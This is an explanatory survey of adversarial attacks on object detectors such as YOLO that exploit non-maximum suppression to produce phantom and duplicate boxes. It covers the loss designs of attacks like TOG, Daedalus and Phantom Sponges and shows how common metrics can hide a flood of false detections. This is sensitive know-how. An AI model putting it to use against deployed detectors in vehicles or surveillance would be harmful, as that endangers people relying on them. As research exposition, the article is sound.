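# Adversarial attacks on object detectors that exploit non-maximum suppression to inflate false positives

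## How a detector turns an image into a list of boxes

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It consists of a neural network and some ordinary code that processes the network's output. Autonomous vehicles, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to identify and locate objects in camera images. In 2015, Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), now one of the most popular families of detectors, and other groups have developed it since. The name refers to the network's single pass over the whole image; some earlier detectors ran a network on thousands of separate regions.

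That single pass produces thousands of overlapping boxes, most of them useless and many of them repeats. A short hand-written routine, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes the repeats to leave one box per object. An attacker who alters the image can make NMS keep extra boxes on a real object that the detector has already found (duplicate boxes), or can feed it boxes where there is no object (phantom boxes). Both count as false positives.

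### Candidate boxes

When YOLOv3 receives a street photograph with one parked car in it, scaled to 416 by 416 pixels, it processes the image on three grids. These have 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), so each cell is 32, 16 or 8 pixels wide. Each cell has three anchor boxes, which are template shapes that the network stretches to fit the objects it finds there. In *YOLOv3* (2018), Redmon and Farhadi got their nine templates by clustering the sizes of the hand-labelled boxes in COCO, a public collection of photographs with 80 object classes. The smallest template is 10 by 13 pixels and the largest is 373 by 326. They say they chose nine templates and three grids more or less arbitrarily.

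For every anchor the network outputs 85 numbers. Four of them, t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h, fix the position and size of the box:

- centre: b_x = σ(t_x) + c_x and b_y = σ(t_y) + c_y
- size: b_w = p_w · exp(t_w) and b_h = p_h · exp(t_h)

Here c_x and c_y count the cells to the left of and above the current one, p_w and p_h are the anchor's width and height, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and so keeps the centre inside its cell. If the car falls in a coarse-grid cell with six cells to its left, t_x = 0 puts the centre 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels, from the left edge. With a 116-pixel-wide anchor and t_w = 0.2, the box is 142 pixels wide. Lowering t_w to −2 shrinks the width to 16 pixels, so a modest change in one output can make a car-sized box very small.

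The fifth number is the objectness score, the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. The other 80 are class scores, one for each COCO class. Redmon and Farhadi made the class scores independent, so a box can score high as both "woman" and "person" in a dataset that has both labels. A box's confidence is usually its objectness times its highest class score, the formula given in *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019), a paper that presents an attack on NMS. If the objectness is 0.9 and the highest class score is 0.8 for "car", the confidence is 0.72. Newer YOLO models often drop objectness, and the current code from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, uses the highest class score as the confidence.

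Each of these rectangles is a candidate box. YOLOv5 has the same nine default anchors as YOLOv3 but normally works on larger images, 640 by 640 pixels, which more than doubles the number of candidate boxes.

| Width of a grid cell | YOLOv3 at 416 pixels | YOLOv5 at 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 | 80 × 80 × 3 = 19,200 |
| 16 pixels | 26 × 26 × 3 = 2,028 | 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 |
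| 32 pixels | 13 × 13 × 3 = 507 | 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 |
| All candidates | 10,647 | 25,200 |

*Phantom Sponges* (2022), another attack paper, reports that the number of candidate boxes depends only on the size of the image. An empty sky and a crowded junction both yield 25,200 candidates in YOLOv5, and only the scores and shapes differ. Nearly all the candidates on a normal image have scores close to zero, so an attacker has many whose scores could be raised. *Overload* (2023), which describes an attack meant to slow detectors down, gives 25,200 as the maximum number of boxes its YOLOv5 models could pass to NMS.

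Our parked car will usually produce more than one strong candidate box. *YOLO -- You only look 10647 times* (2022) found that in YOLOv4, usually one or two grid positions, and at most four, respond strongly to a given object, and that their boxes are nearly the same. Shifting the image by a few pixels made a neighbouring position take over. YOLOv3's training rule helps explain these near-duplicates. Redmon and Farhadi assign each object to the one anchor that fits it best, but they do not penalise the network for a high objectness score on other anchors that overlap the object by more than half.

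### The confidence threshold and suppression

The first filter is the confidence threshold. Ultralytics sets it to 0.25 by default and discards every candidate that scores no higher. Accuracy tests use a lower threshold because the standard COCO accuracy score also counts low-confidence boxes, so *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) uses separate settings for accuracy and speed. A candidate whose score an attacker has raised to 0.1 would therefore appear in an accuracy test but be discarded in ordinary use.

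The filter removes almost all candidates from an ordinary image. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one attack study, YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, passed 101 candidates to NMS before the attack.

NMS then has to decide which of the survivors belong to the same object, and it judges this by overlap alone. The measure is intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes. Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, trace the idea back almost 50 years to edge detection, and describe the greedy version that object detectors use:

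1. Sort the boxes of one class by confidence.
2. Move the highest-scoring box to the final list.
3. Compute the IoU of that box with every box that remains, and delete those at or above the NMS threshold.
4. Go back to step 2 with what is left, until no boxes remain.

Wang and colleagues delete a box whose IoU exactly equals the threshold, while the Ultralytics code keeps it. The difference hardly ever matters in practice.

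Now suppose two 100 × 100 pixel boxes lie on the car, one 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 square pixels. Their IoU is 8,000/12,000 = 0.67, so NMS deletes the lower-scoring box at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps both at 0.7. A higher NMS threshold is more permissive, which is easy to get backwards because a higher confidence threshold is stricter.

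The number of boxes NMS reports also depends on which box has the highest score, even if the scores differ only slightly. Suppose a third box, C, lies another 20 pixels to the right of the first two, A and B. A and C have an IoU of 6,000/14,000 = 0.43, which is below the NMS threshold. If A has the highest score, NMS deletes B and reports A and C. If B has the highest score, NMS deletes A and C and reports only B.

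No single NMS threshold suits every scene. Bodla and colleagues show two horses standing so close together that their boxes overlap heavily, and NMS with a low threshold deletes the second horse's box even though the network gave it a score of 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep more such boxes, but they argue that it would add many more false positives than correct detections, because a detector generates far more boxes than there are objects. Their alternative, soft-NMS, lowers an overlapping box's score instead of deleting the box, and greater overlap lowers the score further. In the linear version, the new score is the old one times (1 − IoU), so a box with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.67 would drop to about 0.26.

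NMS normally compares boxes only within the same class. The Ultralytics code does this by shifting each class's boxes by a different multiple of 7,680 pixels before comparing them, so a "car" box and a "truck" box on the same vehicle never overlap and both can reach the final list. An attacker could therefore get an extra box past NMS by changing only its class, unless the operator has switched on the option that compares all classes together.

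### Where the code limits the number of boxes

Two settings in the Ultralytics code limit the number of boxes before and after NMS. After the confidence filter, `max_nms` passes at most the 30,000 highest-scoring boxes to NMS. After NMS, `max_det` cuts the list to the 300 highest-scoring boxes. Gu and colleagues call the first kind of limit an admission cap and the second an emission cap. An admission cap limits the work a stage has to do, while an emission cap limits what reaches the next stage, such as a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame.

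Gu and colleagues note that YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 both produce fewer than 30,000 candidates, so the admission cap never takes effect at its default value. The one exception is an option in the code, off by default, that enters a box once for every class that scores above the threshold. With 80 classes, a flooded image could then exceed 30,000 entries.

The emission cap limits the output but does not reduce the work NMS does, because the code computes the complete list of survivors before cutting it. Gu and colleagues observe that a greedy routine could in principle stop once it had kept enough boxes, but the implementation that Ultralytics uses does not. The cap also limits false positives to 300 per image, but because the code keeps the highest-scoring boxes, 300 confident phantom boxes would push a less confident real pedestrian off the list.

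(For models that already give one box per object, the same function skips NMS and applies only the confidence filter and `max_det`.)

### How an attacker alters the image

An adversarial example is an input with a deliberate change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a neural network give a wrong output. To find one, an attacker computes how the output would change with each pixel and adjusts the pixels, much as training computes how the error would change with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights.

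The attacker adds a change δ (the perturbation) to the image x, runs the detector on x + δ, and computes a loss L, a number that falls as the detector's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker then computes the gradient of L back through the network to find which way to change each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers L. Finally, the attacker trims δ to the permitted size, keeps the pixel values within their valid range, and repeats the process.

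The perturbation budget is the permitted size of the change δ. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the problem as minimising L while keeping the distance between the altered and original images below a limit ε. For Daedalus, Wang and colleagues instead minimise the size of δ plus a constant times the loss, and search for the constant that gives the best balance. Their method sets no fixed limit on distortion, so the amount depends on how the attack turns out. Comparing the two kinds of attack therefore requires checking how much each one changed the image.

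Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget permits a large change in one place if the rest of the image stays nearly the same. Changing all 1,228,800 values in a 640 by 640 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 35, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Turning a black square of 20 by 20 pixels white gives almost the same L2 norm, but people would see the square at once and probably miss the faint noise.

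A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance from many sample images and adds to every image that follows. Phantom Sponges uses this method. A patch attack changes only a small area but allows any colours there, so the attacker can print the pattern and stick it on an object. According to Nguyen and colleagues, attackers commonly address the problems of printing by averaging the loss over random changes in lighting and viewing angle, and by adding a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

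All of this requires gradients, and computing them directly requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must either send images to the detector and observe the boxes it returns, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Nguyen and colleagues place a gray-box attack between the two, where the attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture without the weights.

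NMS gives an attacker no useful gradient, even in a white-box attack. Wang and colleagues describe it as a set of hard-coded rules that cannot be differentiated. In the example of the two boxes on the car, moving the lower-scoring box further right, from an offset of 20 pixels to 21, 25 or 33, does not change the final list, because the IoU is still above 0.5. At 34 pixels the IoU falls to 0.49 and a second detection appears. Since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny step, it is zero at almost every position.

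The attacker therefore optimises the values computed before NMS. Confidence scores, box positions and box sizes all vary smoothly with the pixels, and so does the IoU of two boxes that partly overlap. A loss can reward higher confidence scores, so that candidates pass the initial threshold. It can also reward less overlap, by moving boxes apart or shrinking them, so that NMS does not delete them. For a phantom box over an empty stretch of road, raising the confidence score may be enough, since there may be no stronger box nearby to suppress it.

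## How false-positive inflation is measured

Researchers identify false positives by comparing the detector's final boxes with the boxes that people have drawn around the objects in each test image (the ground truth). A final box is correct if it has the same class as a ground-truth box, its IoU with that box reaches a chosen value, usually 0.5, and no other final box has already been matched to that object. Every other final box is a false positive, whether it labels an empty stretch of road as a car or overlaps a real car too little.

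The order of matching decides which box gets the object. A lightly edited copy of the COCO evaluation code, hosted on Hugging Face, goes through the boxes of one class from highest to lowest confidence and matches each to the unmatched object it overlaps most. Suppose one box on our parked car has a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6 with the ground truth, and another has a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.95. The first box is matched to the car, and the second counts as a false positive even though it fits better.

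The code makes an exception for regions that the annotators marked as crowds. A box that matches a crowd region counts as neither correct nor false, and any number of boxes can match the same region. An attacker could therefore fill a crowd region with extra "person" boxes without raising the official false-positive count.

### Phantoms, duplicates and other false boxes

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit for diagnosing detector errors, sort false positives by class and by their greatest overlap with a real object:

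| Kind of false positive | Overlap with the ground truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background | No more than 0.1 with any object | "Car" on empty road |
| Duplicate | At least 0.5 with an object of the right class that a higher-scoring box has claimed | Second "car" box on the same car |
| Localisation | Between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | "Car" box on the front third of a car |
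| Classification | At least 0.5 with an object of another class | "Truck" box on a car |
| Both | Between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | "Truck" box on the front third of a car |

The sixth error type, missed objects, covers false negatives. Researchers still use this scheme. For example, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) sorts the boxes that remain after NMS by compatible rules, with a limit of 100 boxes per image.

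A phantom box is normally a background error, but when an attack shrinks boxes, extra boxes on a real object can also count as localisation or background errors. When a small box lies entirely inside the ground-truth box, the IoU is the ratio of their areas. If the ground-truth box for a car is 100 by 100 pixels, an extra box of 80 by 80 inside it has an IoU of 0.64 and is a duplicate. At 50 by 50 the IoU is 0.25, which makes the box a localisation error. At 20 by 20 it is 0.04, so the box is a background error even if it sits in the middle of the car. A large number of background errors is therefore weak evidence that the detector reported objects in empty places. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem for Daedalus by reporting one total for all false boxes, but their figures therefore don't distinguish phantoms from duplicates.

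### The false-positive share

Wang and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the number of all reported boxes:

false-positive share = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision

Here FP is the number of false positives and TP is the number of true positives (correct boxes). Wang and colleagues call the ratio the "FP rate". Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) use the same name in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* and note that the ratio appears mainly in papers on attacks that fabricate objects. Wang and colleagues also describe it as the proportion of redundant boxes that NMS fails to remove, but that would be a different quantity, because its denominator would be the number of redundant boxes that entered NMS.

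In classification, "false positive rate" has another meaning, FP / (FP + TN), where TN is the number of true negatives. If a spam filter flags 20 of 1,000 legitimate messages, its false positive rate is 2%. Nguyen and colleagues apply this formula to detection and define a true negative as an object that the detector does not report and that is not in the ground truth. Nobody can count such objects. A 640 by 640 image contains about 42 billion possible rectangles with corners on the pixel grid, and a detector rightly reports nothing at almost all of them. One could count only the network's candidate boxes, but the result would depend on the size of its prediction grid. If YOLOv5 reported 8 correct and 800 false boxes from its 25,200 candidates, this rate would be about 3%, while the false-positive share of the reported boxes would be 99%.

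The share of output boxes that are false is easy to compute, but it barely changes once it nears 100%. With 8 correct boxes, increasing the false ones tenfold from 800 to 8,000 raises the share only from 99.0% to 99.9%. Dividing the share by one minus itself gives a more useful figure, the number of false boxes per correct box. A share of 90% means 9 false boxes per correct box, 99% means 99, and 99.9%, the highest figure in Wang and colleagues' abstract, means 999.

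The share of reported boxes that are false can also rise without any new false boxes. If a detector reports 8 correct and 8 false boxes, the share is 50%. An attack that hides 7 of the 8 real objects and adds no false boxes would raise it to 89%. If no correct boxes are left, the share is 100% even with only one false box.

The averaging method also affects the result. Wang and colleagues average the rate over 10 or 100 attacked images. Suppose one image has a single reported box, which is false, and another has 1,000 boxes, half of them false. Averaging the two images' rates gives 75%, but pooling all the boxes gives about 50%. A few images with no correct detections can therefore raise the average a lot, even if they contain few false boxes.

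### Counts of boxes before and after NMS

The number of false positives per image has no built-in upper limit, so it still distinguishes an attack that produces 800 from one that produces 8,000. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021), a guide to evaluation in medical imaging, lists this measure. The count needs a baseline because a detector also produces some false positives on clean images, and a busy junction usually gives it more chances to do so than an empty road.

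The emission cap can hide differences in how many boxes survive NMS. With `max_det` at 300, the output is the same length whether NMS leaves 400 boxes or 4,000. The count is therefore censored, meaning that a reading of 300 stands for "300 or more". In the table, the image has eight objects, all detected, and the correct boxes are assumed to have the highest scores and so survive the cap.

| Measure | 2 false boxes | 800 false boxes | 8,000 false boxes |
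|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive share | 20% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| False positives per image | 2 | 800 | 8,000 |
| False-positive share with a cap of 300 | 20% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| False positives per image with a cap of 300 | 2 | 292 | 292 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If `max_det` caps the detector's output at 300 boxes, an image that keeps even one correct box cannot have a false-positive share above 299/300, or 99.7%. A reported average of 99.9% therefore implies either a higher cap or many images with no correct box. The value of `max_det` is also disputed in later retests of these attacks.

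Some papers count the candidates that enter NMS, which the emission cap does not affect. An attack by Gu and colleagues steers phantom boxes towards parts of the image where they interfere least with one another. On YOLOv5s, it raised the number of candidates entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000, three quarters of the maximum. That figure measures the load on NMS rather than the number of false positives, which depends on how much the boxes overlap. NMS would reduce 19,000 identical boxes to one but would keep them all if they were separate.

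Other papers count the objects in the final output. Gu and colleagues report that DetStorm, an attack designed to work with physical objects, increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average, to about six times the original number. If all the original boxes were correct and survived, about 83% of the final detections would be false positives. The figure for Daedalus is 99.9%, but the two attacks shouldn't be ranked by these numbers because the detectors, images and settings differ.

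### Recall and time

Recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector finds, or TP divided by the number of ground-truth objects. It shows whether an attack hides real objects while adding false ones. *Phantom Sponges* aims to preserve the original detections to keep the attack unnoticed for longer, so high recall is a success for the attacker.

Recall after an attack depends on whether it is measured against the ground truth or against the detector's own output on the clean image. If a detector finds 8 of 10 cars in the clean image and 6 of those 8 in the attacked one, its recall against the ground truth falls from 80% to 60%, but its recall against its earlier detections is 75%. Recall alone also can't reveal inflation, because phantom boxes on empty road leave it unchanged. A dense enough flood of boxes might even raise it, if some land on objects the detector had missed.

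Papers on latency attacks mostly report time. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending detectors, the analysis of NMS in *Overload* confirms that the delay grows as more candidates enter NMS. The measured delay also depends on the processor and on how much of the system the researchers time. *Overload* plots the time for NMS alone on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots, while *Phantom Sponges* measures the processing time of whole frames. Timing NMS alone can make the same attack look much more severe. For example, if a frame takes 20 milliseconds, 2 of them for NMS, a tenfold slowdown of NMS adds 18 milliseconds, bringing the total to 38, less than twice the original time.

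If the attacker's extra boxes all overlap and NMS removes them, the extra work can delay the detector's output without adding false positives, so the output can still be correct.

### Why average precision can miss a flood of false boxes

Average precision (AP) is the usual score for a detector on one class, and mAP is its mean over classes. Bolya and colleagues set out the calculation. Collect the boxes of one class from all the test images, label each as correct or false, and sort them by confidence. Then go down the list and compute precision and recall over all boxes with a score of at least c:

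- precision: P(c) = TP(c) / (TP(c) + FP(c))
- recall: R(c) = TP(c) / number of ground-truth objects

The calculation then replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. The COCO code approximates this area by averaging the precision at 101 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

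Suppose an image contains two objects of the same class, and the detector finds them with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. AP is 1. An attacker then adds 100 false boxes of that class, each with a score of 0.5. These rank below both correct boxes, so recall reaches 1 before any false box is counted, and AP stays at 1. But only 2 of the 102 reported boxes are correct, so precision over the whole output is about 2%.

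If the false boxes had scored 0.95, they would have come first in the list. The first two correct boxes would have been numbers 101 and 102, with precisions of 1/101 and 2/102, and AP would have been about 0.02. Both outputs contain the same number of false boxes, and an operator using a confidence threshold of 0.25 would see the same number of them in both.

AP measures how well the scores rank correct boxes above false ones. Redmon and Farhadi criticize this in *YOLOv3*, showing the outputs of two hypothetical detectors that look very different but both get a perfect mAP. They admit that the example is exaggerated, but it is quite realistic for an attack on NMS, because the attacker only has to raise false boxes above the confidence threshold, not above the real detections. If 100 phantom boxes rise from 0.1 to 0.5 while the real objects stay at 0.8 or above, the user of a detector with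 an ordinary confidence threshold sees 100 new objects, but AP does not change.

mAP can also fail to reflect duplicate detections. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes a test with one object and a growing number of perfectly aligned boxes on it, all with 100% confidence. The first box matched the object and gave full recall, so mAP stayed at 100% however many copies followed. Two alternative scores, PDQ and moLRP, did penalise the copies. But moLRP was insensitive to false positives in another of the paper's tests, so replacing mAP with a different summary score does not necessarily solve the problem.

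*Beyond mAP* (2022) shows that adding low-confidence false positives can be a way to game AP. AP ranks boxes by confidence, so an extra box at the bottom of the list may raise AP if it finds a missed object and does not lower AP if it finds nothing. The paper also notes that mAP is highest with a confidence threshold of zero, a setting that would be useless in a car.

Winter and colleagues ran Phantom Sponges on YOLOv3 and found that mAP fell by 16% of its original value, against 91% for OSFD, an attack that disrupts the output without targeting a particular kind of error. They also introduced two measures. APloc, which is AP with all classes merged, fell by 10%. The classification success ratio, which is the fraction of real objects for which the highest-scoring overlapping box has the right class, fell by 11%. They expected small effects because Phantom Sponges tries to preserve the original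 detections. None of the three measures counts the added boxes, so these figures don't show how many there were. APloc depends on ranking, as ordinary AP does, and the classification success ratio excludes phantom boxes away from real objects.

Bolya and colleagues weight each type of error by how much AP rises when it is corrected, which for phantom boxes means deleting them. They argue against simply counting errors because a false positive with a low score reduces AP less. Their approach makes sense for improving a detector's benchmark result, but it would give no weight to the 100 phantom boxes at 0.5, since deleting them would not raise AP. Counting errors by type is therefore a better way to measure attacks.

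### How the COCO code limits the boxes it scores

The COCO code evaluates at most the 100 highest-scoring boxes per category in each image, so with 80 categories it could score up to 8,000 boxes in a single image. If the user switches off category labels, one limit of 100 applies to the whole image. A Chinese summary of COCO's metrics on Tencent Cloud incorrectly states that the limit covers all categories in an image together.

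In the earlier example, a hundred false boxes at 0.95 use up the whole allowance and push out both correct ones, so the official AP is 0 instead of 0.02.

| Score of the 100 false boxes | Precision of the full output | AP without a limit | AP with the COCO limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 0.02 | 0 |

With only 98 false boxes at 0.95, both correct boxes would fit within the limit and AP would be 0.02. If the attacker spread the 100 false boxes evenly over two images, neither image would reach the limit, and AP would again be about 0.02.

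The class of a phantom box also affects the score, because the code skips any category that has no ground-truth objects in the test images. If 50 of the 100 false boxes are labeled "boat" and the test images contain no boats, those 50 are ignored, and AP for the original class is 2/52, or about 0.04. This hardly matters on the full COCO validation set, but a test on ten images will probably lack many of the 80 categories.

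COCO also gives separate AP scores for small, medium and large objects. When it computes the score for large objects, the code ignores unmatched boxes of other sizes. Thousands of tiny phantom boxes can therefore leave that score unchanged, unless they are confident enough to fill the 100 allowed detections, because the code applies that limit before it filters boxes by size.

### How thresholds change the figures

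Every measure of the final output except AP depends directly on the confidence threshold. Imagine an attacked image with 8 correct boxes, all scoring above 0.6, and 5,840 false boxes that survive NMS. Of the false ones, 5,000 score between 0.01 and 0.25, 800 between 0.25 and 0.5, and 40 above 0.5. The results, with no cap on the output, are:

- threshold 0.01: 5,840 false boxes, a share of 99.9%
- threshold 0.25: 840 false boxes, a share of 99.1%
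- threshold 0.5: 40 false boxes, a share of 83.3%

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 removes 95% of the false boxes in this example. Wang and colleagues also used 0.5 for YOLOv3, but they applied it to objectness, so their threshold is not directly comparable with the Ultralytics default confidence threshold. AP changes only if the threshold removes boxes that would have added to the area under the curve. In this example, AP would be the same at all three settings, provided the false boxes belong to the same classes as the real objects.

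Papers often call both the matching IoU and the NMS threshold "the IoU threshold", which makes them easy to confuse. The matching IoU changes only how the boxes are marked, not which boxes the detector reports. Wang and colleagues vary the NMS threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and mark the results at matching IoUs of 0.5 and 0.75. The standard COCO score uses the same range and step size for the matching IoU.

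A higher matching IoU turns some correct boxes into false positives. A box the same size as a 100-pixel-wide car but shifted 20 pixels to one side has an IoU of 0.67, so it is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and false at 0.75. The threshold has a big effect even without an attacker. On COCO, Redmon and Farhadi's largest YOLOv3 setting has an average precision of 57.9 at a matching IoU of 0.5, but 33.0 when averaged over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They also cite a finding by Russakovsky and colleagues that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5, so a person might accept many of the boxes that are false positives under a strict threshold.

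## Attacks that make detectors report objects that are not there

An attacker could make a detector miss a parked car, label it as a boat, or report more cars on the empty road around it. Nguyen and colleagues call these attacks vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication. An attacker could also move the car's box to one side, but their taxonomy has no separate category for this. Their definition of fabrication covers both phantom boxes and duplicate boxes. They class latency attacks separately, as attacks on availability, although the same phantom boxes can both falsify the output and delay it.

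One attack can also cause several of these errors. *DPatch* (2018) describes a visible patch of about 40 by 40 pixels that the detector reports as an object while ignoring everything else in the image. An attacker who only tries to make the detector as wrong as possible can't choose which error it makes. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), Chow, Liu and colleagues show four images on which they attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The detector reported false objects in three of the images and nothing in the fourth.

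Chow and colleagues measure the success of vanishing attacks by the share of original detections that no box covers after the attack, and that of fabrication attacks by the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before. Under the fabrication measure, one extra box counts as much as a thousand, and an attack that adds five phantom boxes while hiding five real objects doesn't count as a success.

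### TOG: the training loss in reverse

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, presented a family of attacks called Targeted Objectness Gradient. These attacks reuse the loss that trained the detector. For YOLOv3, that loss has four parts, where C is a candidate box's objectness score:

- −log C for each candidate responsible for a real object, which pushes C towards 1
- −log(1 − C) for every other candidate, which pushes C towards 0
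- the error in position and size, for responsible candidates only
- the error in class, for responsible candidates only

TOG changes the image in the usual way, by small steps along the gradient of a loss that compares the detector's output with a target list of objects. The attacker chooses the target and whether to lower or raise the loss. TOG uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same amount at each step, 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack takes at most ten steps, and no value may end up more than 0.031 (about 8/255) from the original.

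The vanishing attack uses an empty list as its target. No candidate is then responsible for an object, so only the second part of the loss remains, the sum of −log(1 − C) over all candidates. The attack lowers this sum, which pushes every objectness score towards 0. The fabrication attack in the later of the two papers differs only in sign. It raises the sum, which pushes every score towards 1.

The first paper defined fabrication differently. Its attack used the detector's own output on the clean image as the target and increased the whole loss. This also raises the objectness of empty candidates, but it lowers the objectness of the real detections and corrupts their boxes and classes, so the attack hides objects while fabricating others.

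The loss gradient is larger for candidates that already have some objectness. The derivative of −log(1 − C) with respect to z, the raw network output that the sigmoid function turns into C, is C itself, so it is 500 times as large for a candidate at 0.5 as for one at 0.001. But TOG keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so pixels around a weak candidate still change by a full step, unless a stronger candidate nearby reverses the direction.

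Neither version rewards high class scores for empty candidates. YOLOv3's confidence is objectness times the highest class score, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.99 and a highest class score of 0.2 would fall below a confidence threshold of 0.25. Chow and colleagues still found, in tests at varying confidence thresholds, that the attacks sharply increased the number of detected objects on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD, another single-pass detector. They ran the attacks on the full test sets of COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 object classes. The table gives mAP in per cent.

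| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 |

The two attacks can't be distinguished by these mAP scores, even though vanishing removes detections and fabrication adds false ones. In the first row, mAP is 0.32 after vanishing and 0.25 after fabrication. Fabrication lowers mAP this far only if the false boxes have higher confidence than the real detections or the attack also degrades the real detections, and the table doesn't separate these two effects. In the first paper's example, the false boxes did have high confidence.

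### Patches in the background

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) attacked detectors by making faint changes only to small patches of background. This can work because a detector's output at one place also depends on the pixels around it. Their loss has one term that makes the detector misclassify real objects, one that shifts their boxes out of place, and one that creates phantom boxes.

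The phantom part of the loss uses candidate boxes that overlap no real object but have an IoU above 0.1 with a patch. Each box adds −log s to the loss, where s is the score of its highest-scoring object class. This term is 3.0 when s = 0.05 and 0.1 when s = 0.9, so lowering the loss raises the score of the class that already scores highest. The method starts with three patches for each group of neighbouring objects and extends them in the direction where the gradient is strongest, for up to 250 rounds.

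Li and colleagues tested 13 detectors on 2,000 COCO images. The phantom part alone cut mAP at a matching IoU of 0.5 by about 38% on the eight single-stage detectors and about 20% on the five versions of Faster R-CNN. The drop was probably smaller on Faster R-CNN because the attack targets only its region proposals, and its second stage can still reject false ones. On YOLOv3, mAP fell from 49.0 to 32.7 with the phantom part and to 33.3 with all three parts, so adding the attacks on real objects did not lower it further. With random noise of the same strength, mAP was 49.6.

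They also tried to make the single-stage detectors report people in the background. This reduced mAP by only about 8%, and they concluded that choosing the class makes the attack harder. mAP is a poor test of that conclusion, though it may well be right. A phantom "person" can lower the average precision of only one class in 80, so even reducing that class from 100 to 0 would lower mAP by only 1.25 points. The eight detectors lost between 1.9 and 7.9 points. Most or all of them must therefore have lost accuracy on other classes, and the figures are weak evidence of how many phantom people appeared.

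### Logos that detectors take for traffic signs

*Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) describes an attack that creates new objects instead of altering existing images. The attack uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, here a 64-by-64-pixel logo. It leaves the generator and the detector unchanged and searches for numbers that produce a logo the detector reports as a traffic sign.

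The loss adds up −log p over the detector's region proposals, where p is the probability that the proposal shows the chosen kind of sign. It also includes a penalty on the numbers themselves, based on their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

penalty = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, the distribution the generator saw in training. It kept the logos looking much like the generator's ordinary ones. Without it, the search drifted to unusual numbers and the logos looked artificial.

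Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded in 67% of attempts against Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 network, 76% with Inception v2, and 5% against SSD. A low success rate is only a limited obstacle, because the attacker has time to prepare the logo and needs only one that works. Kotuliak and colleagues also printed nine logos at 20 by 20 centimetres and photographed each from six positions. The two Faster R-CNN models often reported a sign with 99% confidence, but did so less reliably from the most difficult angles and distances. The control group was small, with only two ordinary logos, and the detectors reported no sign on either.

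### Newer tests

These attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and targeted detectors from 2018 or earlier. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (2025), Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues ran TOG's fabrication attack on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, with the original perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps. They trained two sizes of each version on seven combinations of three ship datasets, then used each of the 42 resulting models to attack every model. Of the 1,764 pairings, the 42 white-box attacks, in which the attacker used the target model itself, were generally the most effective. The attack therefore remains effective against newer YOLO versions, at least for an attacker who has the model. But the researchers measured the loss of mAP, not the number of phantom ships.

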